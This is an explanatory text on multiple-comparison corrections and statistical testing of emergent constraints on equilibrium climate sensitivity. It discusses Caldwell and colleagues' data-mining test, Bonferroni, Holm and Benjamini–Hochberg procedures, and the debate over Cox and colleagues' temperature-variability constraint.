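The starting point is a table of 28 rows and 28 columns that contains the correlation of every model with every other. Two models have a high correlation if they tend to depart from the ensemble average in the same direction and on the same quantities. The next step is to find the empirical orthogonal functions (EOFs) of this table. An EOF is a set of weights, one for each model, and the whole collection solves the equation

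C e_k = λ_k e_k

where C is the table of correlations, e_k is the k-th set of weights and λ_k measures how much of the variation in the table that set accounts for. Mathematicians call e_k an eigenvector and λ_k its eigenvalue. The first EOF accounts for as much variation as any single set of weights can, and each later one accounts for as much as possible of what remains while staying uncorrelated with the earlier ones.

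For example, suppose models A and B have a correlation of 0.9 and model C is uncorrelated with both. One EOF adds A and B with equal weights and has an eigenvalue of 1.9. Another is C alone, with an eigenvalue of 1. The last subtracts B from A and has an eigenvalue of 0.1, about 3% of the total variance. Dropping it loses almost nothing and leaves two meta-models, one for the pair and one for C, so no one has to choose between A and B.

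The weights then convert every list of 28 numbers into a shorter list:

x̃_k = Σ e_ik x_i

Here x_i is the value of a quantity in model i, e_ik is the weight of that model in the k-th EOF, and x̃_k is the value for the k-th meta-model. Caldwell and colleagues converted the 41,741 candidates and ECS in this way, then counted how many of the converted candidates had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with the converted ECS.

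For comparison, they replaced the converted ECS with random numbers 1,000 times and again took the 95th percentile of the counts. This step was flawed in the first test because separate random numbers don't reproduce the similarities between related models. It is reasonable here because the meta-models are linearly independent.

The researcher still has to decide how many EOFs to keep, which amounts to assuming an effective number of models. Caldwell and colleagues reported the result for every number they considered reasonable, and the real count was below the 95th percentile in all cases. This is a considerable improvement on the rough correction, where the result was borderline at 24 and could have been challenged by choosing a different number. Caldwell and colleagues concluded that chance could account for the strong correlations with ECS, whatever the number of independent models.

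### What a count of strong correlations can miss

Caldwell and colleagues say that none of the 41,741 candidates has skill at predicting ECS beyond what chance would reasonably produce. Their test compares only the total number of strong correlations with the number that random targets produce. A total within the range of chance can include some real predictors, so the test doesn't show that any particular candidate lacks skill.

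Even when the number of hits is within the range expected by chance, all of them can be real predictors. Suppose the invented archive of 417 different quantities, in 100 identical copies each, is searched using 24 independent models. If all the quantities are unrelated to ECS, about 5.7% of searches will produce 100 or more false hits, which puts the 95th percentile at 100. If instead one quantity controls ECS and no other passes the threshold, the search will return its 100 copies. Since 100 does not exceed the 95th percentile, the test will not show that the archive contains any real predictors. The actual archive is less repetitive, but the same effect makes the test insensitive to a small number of real predictors.

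A count also doesn't measure how far a correlation exceeds the threshold. Candidates with correlations of 0.95 and 0.71 each add one to the total, although chance would almost never produce a correlation of 0.95 across 24 independent models. Comparing the strongest correlation with the strongest from each random target would better detect one outstanding predictor.

Weak predictors are hard to identify with any version of the test. With 24 independent models, around 2,200 of 41,741 unrelated candidates would have an absolute correlation above 0.4 by chance, and a real predictor at that level could not be told apart from them. Caldwell and colleagues call this a drawback of data mining. They concentrated on correlations above 0.7 because those are rare enough to stand out. The search was therefore most sensitive to strong predictors, which they thought were the least likely to exist.

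They state explicitly that the result does not rule out predictors of ECS or a role for data mining in climate science. They think data mining should be used to find candidates for physical investigation, and they published their strongest correlations for that purpose. A correlation found this way still needs a convincing physical explanation and should also hold in other ensembles. They warn that subtropical humidity predicted ECS well in CMIP3 but not in CMIP5.

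The strongest candidates on their list mostly concern the Southern Ocean. That concentration alone is weak evidence, because neighbouring latitudes and related variables would share a single chance correlation. But there is a physical reason to look there. Merrifield and colleagues use the effect of clouds on sunlight in the southern middle latitudes as one check on model quality. They argue that a model with too little low cloud there today lacks the reflective cover that would offset some future warming. This makes a connection with ECS plausible but doesn't confirm any particular item on the list.

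Caldwell and colleagues also suggest predicting a single feedback, such as the response of snow or low clouds, instead of ECS, because individual feedbacks are more closely connected to physical processes. They cite Hall and Qu's snow relation as a constraint of this kind.

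## Statistical corrections for many comparisons

Caldwell and colleagues' meta-model test applies to the archive as a whole, not to individual candidates. To decide which candidates to keep, a researcher needs a correction that applies to each one. Some corrections limit the probability of any false hit, while others limit the share of hits that are false. The two types differ greatly in how many real predictors they miss.

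### Bonferroni and Holm

The family-wise error rate is the probability that a search produces at least one false hit. If a researcher tests 41,741 unrelated candidates at the 5% level, this probability is practically 100%. The Bonferroni correction, named after the Italian mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, keeps it below a chosen level α. The researcher divides α by the number of candidates, m, and counts a candidate as a hit only if its p-value is below α/m. If m₀ of the candidates are worthless, then

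P(at least one false hit) ≤ m₀ × α/m ≤ α

The first step holds because the probability that at least one of several events occurs never exceeds the sum of their probabilities. This is true even when the events are related, so the guarantee holds however similar the candidates are. But the researcher has to count every candidate tried, including the discarded ones, and calculate each p-value from the right number of independent models.

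With 41,741 candidates and α at 5%, a candidate passes only if its p-value is below 0.0000012. Across 28 independent models, this requires an absolute correlation of about 0.78, compared with 0.37 for a single test. The table shows how often real predictors of different strengths would pass, calculated with Fisher's z transformation.

| True correlation with ECS | Chance of passing a single test | Chance of passing after Bonferroni |
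|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 56% | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 93% | 4% |
| 0.7 | 99% | 20% |
| 0.8 | over 99% | 62% |
| 0.9 | over 99% | 99% |

A test's power is the chance that it will detect a real relation. For a predictor with a true correlation of 0.6, the correction cuts the power from 93% to 4%. Raising the power to 50% would take about 55 independent models, roughly twice as many as Caldwell and colleagues had.

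This loss affects the kind of predictor that climate scientists take seriously. *Evaluating Emergent Constraints for Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity* (2018) examined the physical explanations behind published constraints. According to the blog post *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity in global models. Part III* (Lewis, 2018), it covered 19 constraints and found only four credible. Two of the four had correlations with ECS of 0.40 and 0.38 in CMIP5. One concerns the mixing of air over the tropical oceans between the lowest layer of the atmosphere and the layer above it, and the other the height of low tropical clouds. If their true correlations are about 0.4, a search of 41,741 candidates with a Bonferroni correction would almost never find them.

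Part of the loss is unnecessary, because the correction treats near-copies as separate candidates. In the invented archive of 417 different quantities with 100 copies each, dividing α by 417 would be enough to control the error rate. The threshold would then be 0.66, and a predictor with a true correlation of 0.6 would pass about 30% of the time. In a real archive, however, nobody knows the effective number of different quantities.

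Sture Holm published an improvement in 1979. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), the next with α/(m − 2), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its limit. The family-wise error rate is still at most α. If the procedure reaches a worthless candidate, the first one it reaches is the one with the smallest p-value. All m₀ worthless candidates are still on the list at that point, so the limit is at most α/m₀, and the probability that any of them has a p-value below α/m₀ is at most α.

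Holm's method accepts every candidate that Bonferroni's does, and sometimes more, under the same assumptions. The difference can matter with ten candidates, but with 41,741, accepting ten would relax the p-value limit only from α/41,741 to α/41,731, which changes the required correlation by less than 0.00001.

Neither method protects against a wrong count of independent models. If 28 related models carry only as much information as 20 independent ones, about 2.4 of 41,741 worthless candidates will exceed the 0.78 threshold on average, instead of the intended 0.05 at most.

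### What share of the hits is false

The probability of at least one false hit matters most to someone who will act on a single result. A researcher collecting candidates for physical investigation may accept some false hits if most of the list is real. Whether most of it is real depends on the base rate, the share of all candidates that are real predictors.

Williamson and colleagues give a rule of thumb, which they describe as loosely presented. If data mining finds a large number of new constraints at the 90% confidence level, then "roughly one-in-ten will be invalid". But a 90% confidence level means that one in ten worthless candidates will pass. The share of passing candidates that are worthless is a different quantity:

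false share ≈ α(1 − π) / [α(1 − π) + π × power]

Here π is the base rate and α is the significance level. Suppose there are 1,000 candidates, of which 10 are real, and the test has a power of 50% and a significance level of 10%. Then 99 of the 990 worthless candidates pass, along with five of the 10 real ones, so 95% of the 104 entries on the list are false.

The one-in-ten figure is right at 50% power only if about 64% of the candidates are real predictors. Even if the test never missed a real predictor, the share would have to be 47%. A small set of candidates with good physical arguments might come close, but an automatic search through combinations of latitude, season and height will not. The rule therefore greatly understates the risk in the situation it describes. Williamson and colleagues still draw sound advice from it. They want researchers to confirm the physical process behind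 any constraint found by mining, and they warn that this may take years.

The assessment of 19 published constraints cast doubt on more of them than it confirmed, and six had no testable explanation. This gives a rough idea of how reliable such lists are, but not a rate of false hits, because not all of the constraints came from mining and an unexplained constraint is not necessarily false.

A stricter threshold reduces the share of selected predictors that are false, but it also removes real ones. The next table again assumes 1,000 candidates, of which 10 are real, this time with true correlations of 0.6, measured across 28 independent models.

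| Significance level | Correlation needed | False hits expected | Real predictors found | False share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.32 | 99 | 9.7 | 91% |
| 5% | 0.37 | 50 | 9.3 | 84% |
| 1% | 0.48 | 10 | 8.1 | 55% |
| 0.1% | 0.59 | 1 | 5.4 | 16% |
| 0.005% (Bonferroni) | 0.69 | 0.05 | 2.2 | 2% |

### Benjamini and Hochberg's false discovery rate

In practice the researcher knows neither the base rate nor the power, and so cannot choose a row of this table in advance. The Israeli statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published a way around this in 1995. They defined the false discovery rate as the average, over many repetitions of a search, of the share of hits that are false:

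FDR = E[V / max(R, 1)]

V is the number of false hits and R is the total number of hits. The share of hits that are false is V divided by the larger of R and 1, so it is zero when there are no hits.

To keep this rate below a chosen level q, the researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank k for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ kq / m

The candidates ranked 1 to k are the hits. A candidate in this group counts even if its p-value is above its own limit, as long as a later candidate meets its limit.

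If a researcher accepts every p-value up to t, chance produces at most about m × t false hits. Dividing this by the number of accepted candidates gives an estimate of the false share. The procedure picks the largest t at which this estimate is no higher than q. In the example of 1,000 candidates, q = 5% would typically give a correlation threshold of about 0.65 and find three or four of the ten real predictors, compared with about two under Bonferroni.

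A search of 41,741 candidates across 28 independent models would produce about 1.4 correlations above 0.7 by chance. The search would have to find at least 29 such correlations for all of them to count as hits at q = 5%. With 24 independent models, it would have to find at least 118.

The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence. Dividing q by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m extends it to any kind of dependence. For 41,741 candidates this sum is about 11.2, so most of the gain over Bonferroni can disappear. The guarantee also covers only the average share of false discoveries, and the share in any one search may be far from q when the candidates are closely related.

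Near-copies cause another problem, because the procedure counts each one as a separate discovery. Suppose an archive contains one real predictor in 100 versions, all with extremely small p-values, and 41,641 independent worthless candidates. The 100 versions occupy the first 100 ranks and raise the p-value limit for the remaining candidates to about 0.00012. At that level, about five of the worthless candidates will also pass. The list then has roughly 105 entries, and its false share of about 5% matches the procedure's target, but it contains only six different quantities, five of which are worthless.

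### Shuffling the target

The corrections described so far start from a p-value for each candidate. A permutation test instead estimates how strong the best chance correlation in the whole archive is likely to be. The researcher shuffles the 28 ECS values at random among the models, correlates the shuffled values with all 41,741 candidates and records only the largest absolute correlation. After 1,000 or more shuffles, the 95th percentile of these maxima becomes the threshold, and any candidate whose absolute correlation with the unshuffled ECS values exceeds it is significant.

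If ECS is unrelated to every candidate and the models are interchangeable, the real assignment of ECS values is no different from a shuffled one, so its largest correlation will exceed the threshold 5% of the time. The family-wise error rate is therefore 5%. The method does not assume normal distributions. Like Caldwell and colleagues' first test, it randomizes only the target, so it automatically accounts for related candidates. In the invented archive with 100 copies of everything, the threshold would be about 0.66, and nobody would need to know that only 417 quantities were different. If all 41,741 candidates were independent, the threshold would be about 0.78, the same as Bonferroni's.

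Recording the maximum also requires much less computing. Using shuffles to find a separate p-value for each candidate, and then applying Bonferroni, would take more than 830,000 shuffles before any p-value could be small enough to pass.

The main weakness of shuffling is the assumption that the models are interchangeable. Shuffling gives related models unrelated ECS values, as the random targets did in Caldwell and colleagues' first test, so chance correlations look weaker than they are.

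The error can be large. In the ensemble of 14 independent models, each entered twice, shuffling all 28 ECS values separately would give a threshold of about 0.78 for 41,741 independent candidates. The correct threshold is about 0.93, and on average about 46 worthless candidates would exceed 0.78.

In that example, the remedy is to keep the two copies of each model together and shuffle the 14 pairs, which is called a restricted permutation. Real model families are harder to handle because they differ in size and their members are similar but not identical. A researcher could choose one model from each family and shuffle only those, but would lose any information the other members add. Williamson and colleagues describe a related practice, keeping one model per modelling centre, and warn that it may still overestimate the effective number of models. They also note that models with much the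 same code can have very different values of both predictor and target, so it is not always clear how large the correction should be.

### Field significance

Field significance is a weaker claim than the significance of any one candidate. In 1983, meteorologists Robert Livezey and Wilbur Chen set out the standard way to test it on maps where researchers test every grid point separately. Researchers count the points that are significant on their own and compare that count with what chance would produce.

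Suppose a map has 100 independent points and each is tested at the 5% level. On average, five will pass by chance, but nine or more will pass on about 6% of such maps, and ten or more on about 3%. The map as a whole is therefore significant at the 5% level only if at least ten points pass. If the 100 points are really 20 independent ones, each repeated five times, then at least four of the 20 must pass, which means 20 points on the map. Correlations between points on real maps are less regular, so researchers usually estimate the chance distribution from randomized data.

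Counting the correlations above 0.7, as Caldwell and colleagues did, is a test of this type. A significant count is evidence only that at least one relation is real, not which one.

In 2006 the meteorologist Daniel Wilks recommended using Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure for this purpose instead. A map counts as significant if the procedure finds at least one hit. When no relation is real, every hit is false, so the false share of hits is 1 if there are any hits and 0 if there are none. The average of this share, which is the false discovery rate, therefore equals the probability of at least one hit. Limiting the false discovery rate to 5% then also limits the probability of wrongly calling the map significant to 5%. The procedure uses the size of each p-value, not just whether it passes a cut-off, and it identifies which points are hits.

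Neighbouring points on a climate map are closely related, which makes the procedure stricter than intended. Wilks therefore suggested in 2016 setting q at twice the error rate wanted for the map, for example 10% to obtain 5%. This adjustment does not correct for related models, which make the individual p-values too small before the procedure begins.

### Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg in a recent climate study

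Current studies often combine several of these methods. *Classifying detectability and time of emergence across different Stratospheric Aerosol Injection strategies* (Petchetti and Visioni, 2026) examined five proposed strategies for cooling the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The strategies inject the particles at different latitudes but aim for the same global temperature. The study tested whether a statistical classifier could tell from one year's climate which strategy was in use. The data came from a single climate model, with three simulations of each strategy.

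They trained classifiers on different sets of climate variables and tested each one on simulations it had not seen. To test significance, they shuffled the strategy labels 10,000 times, recording the classifier's highest accuracy in any year each time. This allowed for the many years in which a classifier could have scored well by luck. Because successive years of a simulation are related, they moved the label of a whole 35-year simulation at once. Related models would require the same kind of restriction.

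Petchetti and Visioni applied Holm's method to the ten classifiers that were specified in advance. The table shows the seven with p-values below 5%. Its last column gives the limits from Benjamini and Hochberg's method for comparison, though Petchetti and Visioni did not use that method on the ten.

| Variables used by the classifier | p-value | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
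| All variables, global and regional | 0.0006 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| All variables, regional | 0.0009 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| All variables, global | 0.0028 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| Antarctic sea ice | 0.0068 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| Regional precipitation | 0.0127 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| Regional temperature | 0.0132 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| Global precipitation | 0.0366 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |

Four of the ten classifiers pass under Holm's correction. Bonferroni's fixed limit of 0.005 would have excluded one of them, Antarctic sea ice, while Benjamini and Hochberg's method would have accepted six. The outcome for three classifiers therefore depends on the choice of correction.

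Another 20 classifiers were exploratory, each using one variable in one region. For these, Petchetti and Visioni used Benjamini and Hochberg's method with a false discovery rate limit of 5%, and three passed. Treating the two groups differently makes sense because a false claim about one of the main classifiers would be a serious error, while an occasional false entry in an exploratory list is acceptable. Petchetti and Visioni acknowledge that some of the exploratory classifiers that failed may still contain useful information.

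Small samples also limit how many comparisons a permutation test can support. With three simulations per strategy, only about 14,000 of the roughly 1.7 million ways to assign the labels are statistically distinct, so no p-value can be much below 0.0001. Petchetti and Visioni note that this leaves little room to correct for multiple comparisons. With their 10,000 shuffles, even a perfect classifier could not have survived a Holm correction across more than 500 classifiers.

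*Evaluating Predictor-Corrector Dependence in Hard-Constrained Climate Emulators* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came close to such a limit. The paper studies climate emulators, which are neural networks trained to imitate climate models, and tests whether correcting their output to obey physical laws improves their forecasts. It reports 24 comparisons, each based on nine training runs. If the correction had no effect, each run would be equally likely to favour either side, giving 2⁹ = 512 equally likely patterns. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/512, which Holm's method multiplies by 24 to give 0.047. This was the corrected p-value in 23 of the 24 comparisons. With two more comparisons it would have been 0.051, and none of the 23 would have been significant at the 5% level.

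### Enlarging the unexplained variance

All of these methods sort candidates into hits and misses, but they do not correct the estimate of ECS that a researcher then makes from a hit. If screening has inflated the correlation, the uncertainty range of that estimate will be too narrow. In 2020, climate scientists Christopher Bretherton and Peter Caldwell proposed a correction for the estimate itself. As Williamson and colleagues describe it, the researcher chooses one factor and multiplies each constraint's unexplained variance by it.

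A simple version shows the effect. If the explained part of the variance stays the same and the unexplained part grows by a factor F, the share explained falls from r² to

r² / [r² + F(1 − r²)]

If 100 candidate predictors all have a true correlation of 0.4, the best of them will typically show a correlation of 0.73 across 28 independent models. Dividing the ratio of explained to unexplained variance by 2 reduces this to 0.60, which is still far too high. Reducing it to 0.4 takes a factor of about 6. For a worthless predictor, no finite factor is enough, because the explained share should be zero. Hall and Qu's snow relation has held up in two later generations of models and needs no correction for screening, but a factor of 6 would cut its explained share from 92% to 66%.

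The right factor therefore depends on how many candidate predictors there were, how closely they were related and how many independent models were available. A single factor for all constraints will be too large for those that came from a physical argument and too small for those that came from a long search. If the researcher knows the size of the search, simulating it with random targets would give some basis for choosing a factor. Without such a calculation, the factor reflects only a general suspicion that published constraints are overconfident, which is reasonable but doesn't determine a number. The extra terms that Williamson and Sansom propose represent specific ways in which the real climate could differ from the models, so other researchers can at least dispute each one.

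Bretherton and Caldwell combined 11 possible constraints on ECS in two ways. The first method accounts for correlations between the constraints, and the second treats them as related only through ECS. The first, with no adjustment for overconfidence, gave an ECS of 4.1 ± 0.8 °C (two standard deviations either side). The second, with a large adjustment, gave 4.0 ± 1.3 °C. Because the method also changed, the adjustment alone may not explain the whole difference in width.

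The central estimate hardly moved, and in both cases it is about 1 °C above the IPCC's best estimate of 3 °C. Most of the 11 constraints point to a higher ECS than the model average, but this agreement may be weaker than it looks. Williamson and colleagues report that several predictors of ECS with quite different definitions all correlate strongly with one feature of the models, how much the sunlight reflected by clouds changes as the planet warms, so constraints of this kind partly repeat one another. If the relation they share is misleading, they will all be wrong in the same direction, and a larger factor will widen the range without removing the shared error.

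## Whether a prior explanation removes the need for correction

Every correction for multiple comparisons depends on how many candidates a researcher tried. Caldwell and colleagues argue that a researcher who began with a physical explanation needs no correction, and that in this case "a simple t test is sufficient". Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Screening misleads because researchers try many relations and chance makes some of them strong.
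2. A researcher whose explanation prompted the test tried only one relation.
3. The ordinary t-test gives the right error rate for a single relation.
4. Such a researcher can therefore rely on the ordinary t-test.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, and Hall and Qu's snow relation nearly satisfies them. But the t-test gives the right error rate only if the models are independent, and having an explanation does not make them independent. A correlation of 0.40 across 28 independent models has a p-value of 3.5%. If the 28 models provide only as much information as 20 independent ones, the p-value is 8%. The premise that the researcher tried only one relation is even more doubtful, because a physical explanation is usually consistent with more than one correlation.

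### How one explanation permits many tests

Suppose a researcher expects, before opening the archive, that models whose low clouds thin out easily over warm water will have a high ECS. With, say, five ocean regions, four seasons and three reasonable ways to measure cloud, the researcher could calculate 60 correlations, any of which would count as a test of the idea. If the idea is wrong and the 60 correlations are independent, there is a 95% chance that at least one will pass the 0.37 threshold for 28 models, and on average one will exceed 0.45. In practice the correlations would overlap, and the risk would be lower. The explanation has reduced the search from tens of thousands of candidates to a few dozen, but the t-test assumes that only one was tested.

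Trying several analyses and reporting one that reaches significance is known as p-hacking. The psychologists Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn simulated it in 2011, using experiments with no real effect. Their simulated researcher could choose between two outcome measures, add participants after a disappointing first result, adjust for sex, or drop one of the experimental conditions. Together, these options raised the rate of false positives from 5% to 61%. Simmons and his colleagues did not attribute p-hacking to dishonesty, because researchers have to make such choices anyway and tend to find good reasons for the ones that produce significant results.

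In 2013 Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken described a version of the problem that arises even when the researcher runs only one analysis, which they called the garden of forking paths. The cloud researcher might see on some maps that the models differ most in the southern summer, and test only that season. If the models had differed most in the northern autumn, she would have tested that instead, and would have been just as sure that her theory justified the choice. Her procedure includes the choice of season, so the p-value for the southern summer alone is too small. Gelman and Loken stressed that this can happen even when the researcher really did form the hypothesis before the analysis.

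The size of the search is then unknown. The researcher computed and recorded only one correlation, but the search also includes those she would have computed if the data had looked different. Nobody can count those, so there is no m to put into the Bonferroni correction. A permutation test could allow for her choice only if she wrote down a rule for choosing the season and applied it again to every shuffled data set.

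One remedy is to publish the whole analysis plan before seeing the data. This is difficult with a climate archive, because the output is public and researchers already know much about it when they form their ideas. Anyone who has read Caldwell and colleagues' list of strong correlations can now propose a physical explanation for one of its Southern Ocean predictors and then test it on the same CMIP5 models. The explanation would precede its first test, even though the correlation was already known.

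### Failures that nobody publishes

Even a researcher who makes no such choices is usually one of many people working on the same archive. If 20 teams each test one mistaken explanation, and their predictors are unrelated, there is a 64% chance that at least one team will get a significant result. That team can truthfully report testing only one relation. Teams that find nothing have little reason to write a paper. Williamson and Sansom quote an email from a climate scientist saying that "nobody publishes an emergent constraint that doesn't correlate". Journal readers therefore see the successful test without knowing how many others failed.

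A good explanation does help in another way, by raising the base rate, the share of tested relations that are real. Suppose one in four physical arguments is right, and a test at the 5% level detects 60% of the real relations. About 20% of the significant results will then be false. In an automatic search where one candidate in 1,000 is real, almost 99% of the significant results from the same test would be false. The advantage of a good explanation holds even if researchers tried many relations, but flexible analysis can remove much of it. If the choices described above raise the actual false-positive rate from 5% to 30%, and also raise the detection rate to 80%, about 53% of the significant results will be false.

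### A predictor derived from theory

If any constraint on ECS deserves an uncorrected t-test, it is the one that Cox, Huntingford and Williamson (2018) proposed in *Emergent constraint on equilibrium climate sensitivity from global temperature variability*. They derived both the predictor and the form of the relation from a simple theory, the Hasselmann model, which treats the planet as a single box that stores heat:

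C dT/dt = Q − λT

T is the departure of global temperature from its normal value, C is the heat capacity of the box, Q is the heating applied to it, and λ is the extra heat the box loses for each degree of warming. If doubled carbon dioxide adds a constant heating Q₂ₓ, the box warms until the extra heat loss equals Q₂ₓ, so ECS = Q₂ₓ/λ.

Random weather also heats and cools the box from year to year. When λ is small, the temperature wanders further and takes longer to return, so a planet with a high ECS should also have large, persistent natural variations. If the random heating has a standard deviation of σ_Q, the variance of temperature is σ_T² = σ_Q²/(2λC), and the correlation between one year's temperature and the next is α = e^(−λ/C). Dividing the variance by −ln α, which equals λ/C, removes the unknown heat capacity. The square root of the result is the predictor, Ψ:

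Ψ = σ_T / √(−ln α) = σ_Q / (√2 λ)

ECS = √2 (Q₂ₓ/σ_Q) Ψ

Cox and colleagues assumed that the ratio Q₂ₓ/σ_Q was roughly the same in every model, and so predicted a slope of 12.2. Across 16 CMIP5 models, they found a correlation of 0.77 and a slope of 12.1. They combined this relation with the observed temperature record to estimate an ECS of 2.8 °C, with a 66% range of 2.2 to 3.4 °C, less than half as wide as the IPCC's old likely range.

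The theory still left several choices open. It applies to random variations, so Cox and colleagues first had to remove the long-term warming, which they did by fitting a straight line within a moving window and keeping the departures from it. They tried a range of window lengths and chose 55 years, which gave nearly the narrowest range for ECS and a slope that matched the theory. They used 16 of the 39 available historical simulations, one from each modelling centre, choosing the version that best reproduced the observed warming. They reported these checks, and found that using all 39 simulations gave a slightly weaker relation but a very similar ECS.

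These choices are unlikely to have produced the correlation by themselves. If the 16 models are independent, an r of 0.77 has a p-value of about 0.0005, and it would take more than 100 independent attempts to have a 5% chance of finding a correlation this strong. Different window lengths applied to the same simulations give closely related results, so trying a few dozen window lengths amounts to far fewer independent attempts. The choices matter more for the estimate of ECS and for whether the theory accounts for the relation.

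### What the critics found

Rypdal, Fredriksen and colleagues, in *Emergent constraint on equilibrium climate sensitivity is an artefact of historical forcing*, repeated the analysis with other windows and with a shorter record. Po-Chedley, Proistosescu and colleagues (2018), in *Climate constraint reflects forced signal*, also changed the period and computed Ψ from control simulations, in which greenhouse gases, volcanic activity and solar output do not change.

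| Analysis | Source | Central ECS (°C) | 95% interval (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 55-year windows, 1880–2016 | Cox and colleagues | 2.8 | 1.6 to 4.0 |
| 5-year windows | Rypdal and colleagues | 3.4 | – |
| 25-year windows | Rypdal and colleagues | 2.5 | – |
| 75-year windows | Rypdal and colleagues | 2.9 | – |
| Record ends in 1975 | Rypdal and colleagues | 3.2 | about 1.8 to 4.6 |
| Record ends in 1962 | Po-Chedley and colleagues | 3.3 | 1.9 to 4.7 |
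| Model Ψ from control simulations | Po-Chedley and colleagues | 4.0 | 2.6 to 5.4 |

Changing the window moves the central estimate by up to 0.6 °C, which is within the uncertainty Cox and colleagues stated. Shortening the record is a more serious problem, because with data only up to 1975, Ψ does not reduce the uncertainty. The estimate is then 3.2 °C with a standard deviation of 0.7 °C, while the models without observations average 3.3 °C with the same standard deviation. Rypdal and colleagues conclude that the original result came from the strong greenhouse warming of the last 40 years, which the straight-line fit had not fully removed.

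Po-Chedley and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They averaged ten simulations of one model that differed only in their random weather, which isolated the warming that all ten shared. Subtracting this average gave lower values of Ψ after about 1950 than the straight-line method did. In the control simulations, which lack this warming, Ψ and ECS still had a correlation of 0.80 over the full length of each simulation. But when the researchers cut the simulations to 137 years, the length of the historical record, only about 7% of their samples gave a correlation as strong as 0.77. Random variability therefore does seem to carry information about ECS in these models, though records as short as the historical one rarely show such a strong correlation.

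Po-Chedley and colleagues also added six models that Cox and colleagues had listed but left out of the main analysis, which reduced r² from 0.59 to 0.42. Adding five more reduced it further. Cox and colleagues had kept one model per centre to avoid counting related models twice, but Po-Chedley and colleagues replied that models from the same centre can differ widely in both Ψ and ECS. If the 22 models are independent, an r² of 0.42 has a p-value of about 0.001, so the relation is still significant, but Ψ is a noticeably poorer predictor of ECS.

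The correlation also depends on which simulation is used for each model, and the theory provides no basis for choosing one. Many models have several historical simulations that start from slightly different weather. In the later study *Testing the assumptions in emergent constraints*, Williamson, one of Cox's co-authors, drew 1,000 random selections of one simulation per model from 15 CMIP5 models. The correlation between Ψ and ECS averaged 0.59 but ranged from 0.14, which is far from significant, to 0.82. Williamson got 0.66 by following the convention of using each model's first simulation where it existed, which prevents anyone from picking a favourable set.

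Rypdal and colleagues also objected to the fitted line. In the theory, ECS is proportional to Ψ, so the line should pass through zero, but Cox and colleagues' fit includes a constant, which Williamson and Sansom estimate at 1.23 °C. For the observed Ψ of 0.13, the fitted slope and constant give an ECS of 2.8 °C, while a line through zero with the theoretical slope would give only 1.6 °C. The close match between the two slopes, 12.1 and 12.2, was one of the reasons for preferring the 55-year window, but it therefore supports the theory less than it appears to.

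Others criticised the theory as too simple. Rasmus Benestad (2018), in *The claim of reduced uncertainty for equilibrium climate sensitivity is premature*, fitted the one-box equation to simulated temperatures and found that it missed the effect of volcanic eruptions and sometimes gave a negative heat capacity, which is physically impossible. He also calculated that it underestimates ECS, giving an average of 2.36 °C for models whose true values run from 2.1 to 4.4 °C. That part of his test is weak because he used a heating of 2.43 watts per square metre for doubled carbon dioxide. The usual figure of about 3.7 would raise the average to roughly 3.6 °C.

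### The reply

According to Williamson, Cox, Williamson and colleagues (2018) accepted in *Cox et al. reply* that their method does not remove all of the warming caused by greenhouse gases and other outside influences, as Po-Chedley and colleagues and Brown, Stolpe and Caldeira (2018), in *Assumptions for emergent constraints*, had shown. But they argued that the remaining warming helps put the models in the right order, because if every model receives the same heating, the more sensitive ones will respond more strongly and have a higher Ψ. They supported this with simulations of one-box and two-box models tuned to imitate the CMIP5 ensemble.

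*Theoretical foundations of emergent constraints* (Williamson, Cox and Nijsse, 2018) shows mathematically that a nearly straight-line relation between Ψ and ECS also holds in models that are more realistic than the theory's single box and include a deep ocean. Ψ depends mostly on changes over a few years, which the single box represents well. The 55-year window also has a physical justification. The climate models have a fast response of about 4 years and a slow one of about 200, and the window removes the slow response while keeping the fast one. However, windows of 25 and 75 years also lie between these timescales, so this argument supports a broad range of windows and not 55 years in particular.

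The argument about shared warming is plausible, but it differs from the explanation that prompted the test. Cox and colleagues had predicted a relation between ECS and random variability. The relation they found came partly from the response to greenhouse gases, and they explained that part only after critics had pointed it out. The new explanation also requires the heating to be the same in every model. Cox and colleagues had noted in their original paper that the heating differs between models, which is one reason why models with high and low sensitivity can both match the observed warming. A t-test based on the original explanation therefore can't support the whole result, even though they began with a theory. The relation was also much weaker in CMIP6.

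### Testing the explanation itself

Researchers often find it hard to establish whether an explanation came first, but they can check whether it is correct. In *Evaluating Emergent Constraints for Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity*, Caldwell, Zelinka and Klein checked the explanations for 19 published constraints. They split each predictor's correlation with ECS into contributions from different physical processes and regions, then compared these with the proposers' explanation.

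This is possible because covariances can be added. If the differences in ECS between models are a sum of parts Y₁, Y₂ and so on, such as the contributions of low clouds and of snow, then

r(X, ECS) = Σ cov(X, Y_k) / (σ_X σ_ECS)

Suppose a predictor based on low clouds has a correlation of 0.70 with ECS. If 0.55 of this comes from the low-cloud term, that is consistent with the explanation. If 0.50 comes from sea ice instead, the correlation is real in these models but the explanation is wrong, and there is little reason to expect the correlation to hold for Earth.

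Only four of the 19 explanations passed. All 19 constraints had been published in the scientific literature, most with some physical argument, so an argument good enough for publication does not justify skipping further checks.

Passing the test is not conclusive either, because a chance correlation can appear to confirm an explanation that involves low clouds. If low clouds account for 70% of the variance in ECS, then a predictor that correlates with ECS only by chance will, on average, get about 70% of its correlation from low clouds. Splitting the correlation by region makes this less likely, but the test still uses the same few dozen models.

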